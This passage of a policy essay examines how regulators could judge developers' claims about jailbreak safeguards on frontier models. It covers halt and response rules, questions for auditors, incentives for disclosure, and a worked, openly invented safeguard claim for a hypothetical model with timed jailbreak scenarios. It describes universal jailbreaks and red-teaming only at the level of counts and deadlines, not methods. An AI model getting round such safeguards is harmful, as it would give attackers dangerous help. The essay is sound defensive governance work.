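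This rule is more closely tied to harm than a rule about any break, but it requires skilled testers and a baseline that doesn't change when rivals release new models.

Neither model would have failed under the response rule. Anthropic had promised only to move quickly if somebody found a public universal jailbreak, and Amazon's finding wasn't one. OpenAI promised to reproduce, fix and retest reported jailbreaks but set no deadline. The rule works only when a developer has made a promise that it can break. Even then, it offers little protection against an attack that finishes before the deadline.

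The US government seems to have ended the Fable 5 dispute with something like this rule. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic and the Commerce Department had agreed on new guardrails and classifiers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. His sentence sets no deadline, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken the agreement.

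| Rule | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt after any serious break | Halt, if a narrow break counts | Halt |
| Halt if the break adds real capability | Keep online, unless harder tests show a gain | Probably hold back until fixed |
| Halt if the promised response fails | Keep online, since no promise covered the break | Release, since there was no deadline to miss |
| What happened | Halted | Released |

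None of the rules produces both of the actual outcomes, so a regulator would do better to combine them. If a break adds no capability over a fixed baseline, the developer should record it and carry on. If it does add capability, the regulator should set a deadline for fixing it and hold the developer to it. A halt is justified if the developer misses that deadline, or if someone could complete a severe attack before the deadline.

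For Fable 5, this would have meant testing Amazon's method on problems that only a Mythos-class model could solve, and leaving the model online unless the method worked. For GPT-5.6, a deadline wouldn't have been enough, because some cyberattacks take only hours. Approval would have had to rest on OpenAI's argument that even a jailbroken model was unlikely to cause severe harm, and a regulator would have needed the private safeguards report to judge that argument.

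### Five questions to ask of a claim

A regulator or auditor can ask the same five questions of any safeguard claim. The table applies them to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and to Anthropic's June statement about Fable 5.

| Question | OpenAI on GPT-5.6 | Anthropic on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the developer claim? | The safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | The safeguards greatly reduce misuse and leave risks comparable to those of existing models |
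| For which attackers? | Mid-tier states, terrorist and criminal groups, and moderately skilled people attacking weak targets | Not stated |
| On whose evidence? | Its own staff, four private organisations and the UK AI Security Institute | Its own staff, private organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and the US government |
| What would count as failure? | Not stated | Not stated, though help that only a Mythos-class model could give would contradict the comparison |
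| What follows from a failure? | Reproduce, fix and retest, with no deadline | Detect and shut down attacks "quickly" |

An auditor or regulator should first note the exact wording of a claim and the version of the document it comes from. A claim about "safeguards" may cover the whole system or only the model's refusals. If the company makes a strong claim in its summary and a weaker one in a later chapter, they should ask which one the executives approved.

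Naming the attackers shows whether the evidence fits the claim. A test with novices, for example, would reveal little about state-backed hackers.

The auditor should get evidence directly from the testers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 summarises METR's assessment but also links to the full report, which is the better source. Where no report is public, the auditor can ask the testers how long they worked, which version they attacked, and whether they agree with the developer's summary.

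Rejected reports need special attention because the developer decides what counts as a jailbreak. If an auditor checked a random 59 of the 2,000 unsuccessful submissions to Anthropic's private bounty and agreed with every rejection, the auditor could be 95% confident that Anthropic had wrongly rejected fewer than one in twenty, but that could still be almost 100 jailbreaks. The auditor should therefore check all the submissions that came close to succeeding and a random sample of the others.

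If the developer hasn't stated what would count as failure, the auditor should ask which result would have stopped the launch. It is revealing if the developer can't specify one. A developer that names a result should also say who makes the decision when it occurs, what that person has to do, and by when. The auditor can then check whether the deadline was met in past cases.

### Making candour safer than vagueness

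OpenAI gave critics their best evidence against GPT-5.6 by publishing the institute's results. If regulators had halted the launch because of those results, other companies would have learned to commission fewer tests or describe the results more vaguely. A system card that reported only "extensive external testing" would have attracted less criticism, even if the model's safeguards were worse.

State law can also give developers good reason to remove specific deadlines from their frameworks. Suppose a developer commits to a four-day deadline, fixes 26 universal jailbreaks in a year, and misses the deadline twice. If each miss counts as a violation, it could owe up to $2 million in California and $4 million in New York. A competitor that had promised to act "promptly" could take two weeks every time and probably owe nothing. The exemption for honest and reasonable statements wouldn't help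 the first company, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow a framework.

Fear of lawsuits may also make a developer prefer not to acknowledge a jailbreak report at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though it later withdrew some of that support. They take this as a sign that liability worries developers.

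Regulators can make vague claims less advantageous by specifying what developers must disclose. The list could include the number of testing rounds, the hours each break took, the definition of "universal" and the deadline for fixes. Developers would then break the rules by leaving an entry blank, but not by reporting an unflattering number. New York's requirement that frameworks be detailed is a possible starting point. Illinois already requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments so that people can verify claims about models, but the summaries will be hard to compare until companies have to report the same quantities.

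The law could also protect developers that report their own failures. For example, a universal jailbreak wouldn't by itself count as a violation if the developer reported it to the regulator within three days, but hiding it would. The danger is that developers would report breaks without fixing them. The protection should therefore end if a developer repeatedly misses its deadlines, or keeps a model online after its own risk estimate exceeds its threshold.

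Some jailbreak reports could stay confidential at first. California, New York and Illinois already exempt incident reports from public-records requests and plan to publish anonymised totals. They could extend these rules to severe jailbreaks that haven't yet hurt anyone, so that officials would hear about a weakness before a catastrophe. But customers couldn't learn from anonymised totals which company had the weak safeguards, so the regulator should name the developer once the fix is in place.

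Developers might still grade their own failures leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include the number of times it did so. Regulators could also run a standard test on every major model, so that there is a public result even for companies that publish nothing about their safeguards.

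Attorneys general don't have to wait for new laws, because penalties in all three states depend on how severe the violation is. An attorney general could announce that a missed deadline will count as minor if the developer discloses it promptly and as severe if the developer conceals it. A company could then keep the four-day deadline in its framework without risking the maximum penalty each time a fix took five days.

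## A specimen claim, written out and tested

The specimen claim below concerns Larch 2, a hypothetical model that its developer releases to the public at 9 am on 1 March 2027. The sentence after each clause explains why it is included.

> **Harms and attackers.** This claim covers chemical and biological weapons projects that would take at least two weeks, by attackers with no relevant training and less than $30,000. It does not cover trained scientists, governments or cyberattacks.

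Readers need to know which misuse would count against the claim. Anthropic gave similar information in July 2026 when it listed fraud and game cheating as outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers.

> **Tests.** Eighteen testers from two outside firms attacked earlier versions for 1,500 hours, with live feedback on what our classifiers blocked. They found three universal jailbreaks, and we blocked all three. They then attacked the version we are releasing for 400 hours and found none.

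Only the last 400 hours directly concern the released version, so readers need both totals.

> **Expected breaks.** We expect outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, perhaps within hours of release, and we plan for 12 a year. A jailbreak counts as universal if it gets useful answers to at least 30 of 60 test requests. An outside laboratory keeps the requests secret and grades the answers.

With a stated number, readers can tell an expected break from a sign that the plan has failed.

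> **Risk threshold.** We will offer Larch 2 to the public only while we estimate that it adds less than 300 units of harm a year, compared with a world without AI assistants. We estimate that it adds harm at a rate of 200 units a year while no universal jailbreak is open and 550 while one is. With 12 jailbreaks open for five days each, the year's total would be about 258.

A limit set before launch is harder to move once the model is earning money.

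> **Response.** We will confirm or reject each reported universal jailbreak within one day and tell the person who reported it. We will block it within four days of confirmation. A variant that gets past our fix counts as a new jailbreak. If we miss a deadline, we will announce it the next day.

Without a limit on confirmation, the developer could keep a four-day promise by taking a month to confirm.

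> **Published figures.** Each month we will publish the severity of every universal jailbreak and the dates of its first known use, report, confirmation and fix. We will include jailbreaks that are still open and the number of reports the laboratory rejected.

Anyone can use the dates to check the deadlines and add up the days of exposure.

> **Restricted access.** We will limit Larch 2 to vetted users within one day if universal jailbreaks have been open on more than 26 of the past 91 days, or if one stays open for 14 days after confirmation. Our head of safety makes this decision, and nobody can overrule it. We will restore public access only when our estimate is back below 300 units.

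The clause names a person because the Future of Life Institute found that developers' frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

> **Lapse date.** This claim lapses on 1 September 2027, or earlier if we loosen a safeguard or make the model more capable. If we have not published a new claim by then, we will limit Larch 2 to vetted users.

Evidence about safeguards goes out of date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* advises reviewers to ask how long a safety case stays valid and why.

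The 26-day limit follows from the threshold, which allows about 104 days of open jailbreaks a year, or 26 in 91.

The amount of testing is realistic. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the US think tank CNAS, Anthropic's defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming by January 2026 without a universal jailbreak. The forecast of 12 breaks a year is easier to criticise. Larch 2's testers found one universal jailbreak per 500 hours, so outsiders would reach 12 a year with only 6,000 hours of equally skilled effort. Anthropic's 2025 public challenge drew more than 3,000 hours in a week, although much of it came from beginners.

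Cyberattacks would need a separate claim because some finish long before a four-day fix is complete. That claim would probably be that only vetted users have access to the relevant abilities from the start.

### A jailbreak five hours after launch

At 2 pm on launch day, somebody posts a universal jailbreak on a public forum. The laboratory tries it on the 60 secret requests, gets useful answers to 41, and confirms the jailbreak at 8 pm. The developer retrains a classifier and blocks it on Wednesday 3 March, the third day.

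The developer has kept every clause. It had forecast such a break and fixed this one within four days. The jailbreak worked for about two days, which adds roughly 2 units to the year's expected harm.

The developer and the person who posted the method might still disagree about whether it was a real jailbreak, as happened with Fable 5. Kovacs reported that Anthropic cited its own review of recent usage, which had found no sign of anyone getting genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards. Outsiders could not check that review. For Larch 2, a laboratory that didn't build the model counts the answers. CNAS proposes a similar role for two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and try them on other companies' models.

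If the method had produced answers to only 29 of the requests, the four-day promise wouldn't have applied. The developer would still have had to include the method's effect in its 200-unit estimate, since attackers could use those 29 answers.

The developer also has to publish a severity grade, which would be more credible on a shared scale than on the developer's own. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a scale based on capability gain, scope and ease of use. CNAS would also grade depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Depth matters for Larch 2 because a novice building a weapon would need help over many exchanges.

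### A variant that takes 12 days to fix

On 5 April, a researcher reports a variant that gets past the March fix. The laboratory confirms it on 6 April. The developer should block it by 10 April but doesn't do so until 18 April.

The developer has broken its response promise by eight days. The researcher can prove this without company records by running the method again on 11 April. If the developer had been allowed to treat the variant as part of the first jailbreak, it could have called the matter closed on 3 March.

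The claim about risk still holds. The variant was open for 13 days, which brings the total since launch to 15 days, well within both the yearly and the 91-day limits. It adds about 12 units to the year's expected harm. Access stays public because the fix came less than 14 days after confirmation.

This delay is a reason to doubt the developer's future deadlines, but it doesn't yet justify withdrawing the model from public use. The claim also sets a deadline for each fix because the yearly limit alone would have allowed eight such delays.

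### A new jailbreak every week

From Monday 5 July, somebody finds a new universal jailbreak every week. The laboratory confirms each one after a day, and the developer blocks it four days later. The developer meets every deadline, but a universal jailbreak is now open for five days in every seven. Extra harm is running at a yearly rate of:

200 + 350 × 5/7 = 450 units

Even if confirmation were instant, the rate would be 400. The true figure may be higher than 450, because patient attackers could save their questions for the open days.

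The five jailbreaks in July and early August use up 25 days. The sixth appears on 9 August, and on 10 August the total passes 26 days, so the developer has to limit Larch 2 to vetted users by the next day. The developer has recorded only eight universal jailbreaks since launch, fewer than the 12 it planned for the year, so a condition based on the number of jailbreaks would not have been met.

The developer could have avoided the restriction by shortening its response time early enough. If it had noticed the pattern after three weeks, it would already have used 15 of its 26 days, leaving 11 for the next ten weeks. It would then have had to confirm and close each jailbreak within about a day of its appearance, and deploying a retrained classifier can take longer than that.

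If a day is too short, the developer has to do more than fix jailbreaks one at a time. The responses CNAS lists range from patching the jailbreak to correcting the safeguards as a whole, checking users' identities and ending public access. Weekly breaks suggest that the fixes leave a shared weakness in place. The developer could limit access to vetted users while it looks for that weakness, and lower its estimate before reopening the model to the public.

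### The weak version

The developer could have written this about the same model after the same tests:

> Larch 2 has our most robust safeguards yet. In extensive testing, outside experts found no universal jailbreak in the final version. No safeguard is perfect, but we are confident that ours sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. We monitor the model continuously and respond promptly to new threats.

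The developer could defend every sentence of this claim after all three events. The final version did pass its test, the developer may still be confident in August, and nobody can say whether 12 days counts as prompt.

The words "in the final version" leave out the three universal jailbreaks that testers found in earlier versions. They also make finding none sound like stronger evidence than it is. If the fixes had achieved nothing and testers were still finding an average of one jailbreak per 500 hours, they would have had a 45% chance of finding none in the last 400 hours.

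A reader of the weak version also couldn't tell whether the safeguards were meant to stop ransomware, or whether the launch-day jailbreak surprised the developer. In August, customers would have no warning that the developer might soon withdraw public access, and a regulator who thought it should would have no commitment to cite. The weak version has no end date, so the developer could keep quoting it after replacing the safeguards the testers attacked.

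The weak version is shorter, which matters in a launch post. But a developer can fit the most important commitments into two sentences and link to the rest:

> We expect outsiders to find universal jailbreaks in Larch 2, and we will block each one within four days of confirming it. If such jailbreaks are open on more than 26 days in any 91-day period, we will limit the model to vetted users.

### Which numbers a real developer could supply

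The numbers in the specimen are invented, except for the $30,000 budget and the two-week minimum, which come from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. That paper leaves the threshold as a letter and suggests measuring harm in deaths or financial damage, so a real developer would have to replace the "units" with one of these. The figures of 300, 200 and 550 come from the worked example of the uplift model.

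A developer already records the hours of testing and the dates of reports and fixes. The AI Security Institute publishes a template of questions for evaluating misuse safeguards, which would help with the clause on tests. A developer can estimate its response time by rehearsing with jailbreaks that its own staff have found. The number of breaks is harder to predict, but a few months of published figures would improve the forecast.

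The estimates of 200 and 550 units are the hardest numbers to supply, because they depend on how many people will attempt an attack and how much damage a successful one would do. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine security experts estimated such quantities for one type of cyberattack, discussed their differences and estimated again. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Experts on biological weapons would probably find this even harder, since they have far fewer past attacks to study.

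The researchers also asked language models to play the experts. The models often predicted a much smaller effect from AI than the human experts did, and with less uncertainty. A developer that used them to fill in missing numbers could get an estimate that was too low and looked too certain.

Modest errors in these estimates would change what the developer can promise. Suppose the developer has underestimated the number of attempts:

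| True number of attempts | Extra harm with no jailbreak open | Extra harm with one open | Days a year jailbreaks can be open |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 200 | 550 | 104 |
| 20% higher | 240 | 660 | 52 |
| 50% higher | 300 | 825 | 0 |

If attempts are 50% more common than the developer thought, Larch 2 is at its threshold before anybody breaks the safeguards.

A sceptic could fairly say that "300 units" makes a guess look like a measurement. The researchers behind the cyber estimates advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists the validation of such models among the open questions. This uncertainty is a further reason to publish each estimate as a range.

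A developer that can't defend any range could still publish most of the specimen. Outsiders could hold it to the four-day deadline, the monthly figures and the lapse date without knowing how much harm a jailbreak causes. The developer could keep the 26-day trigger too, but would have to admit that it had chosen the number by judgement and didn't know how much risk it allowed.
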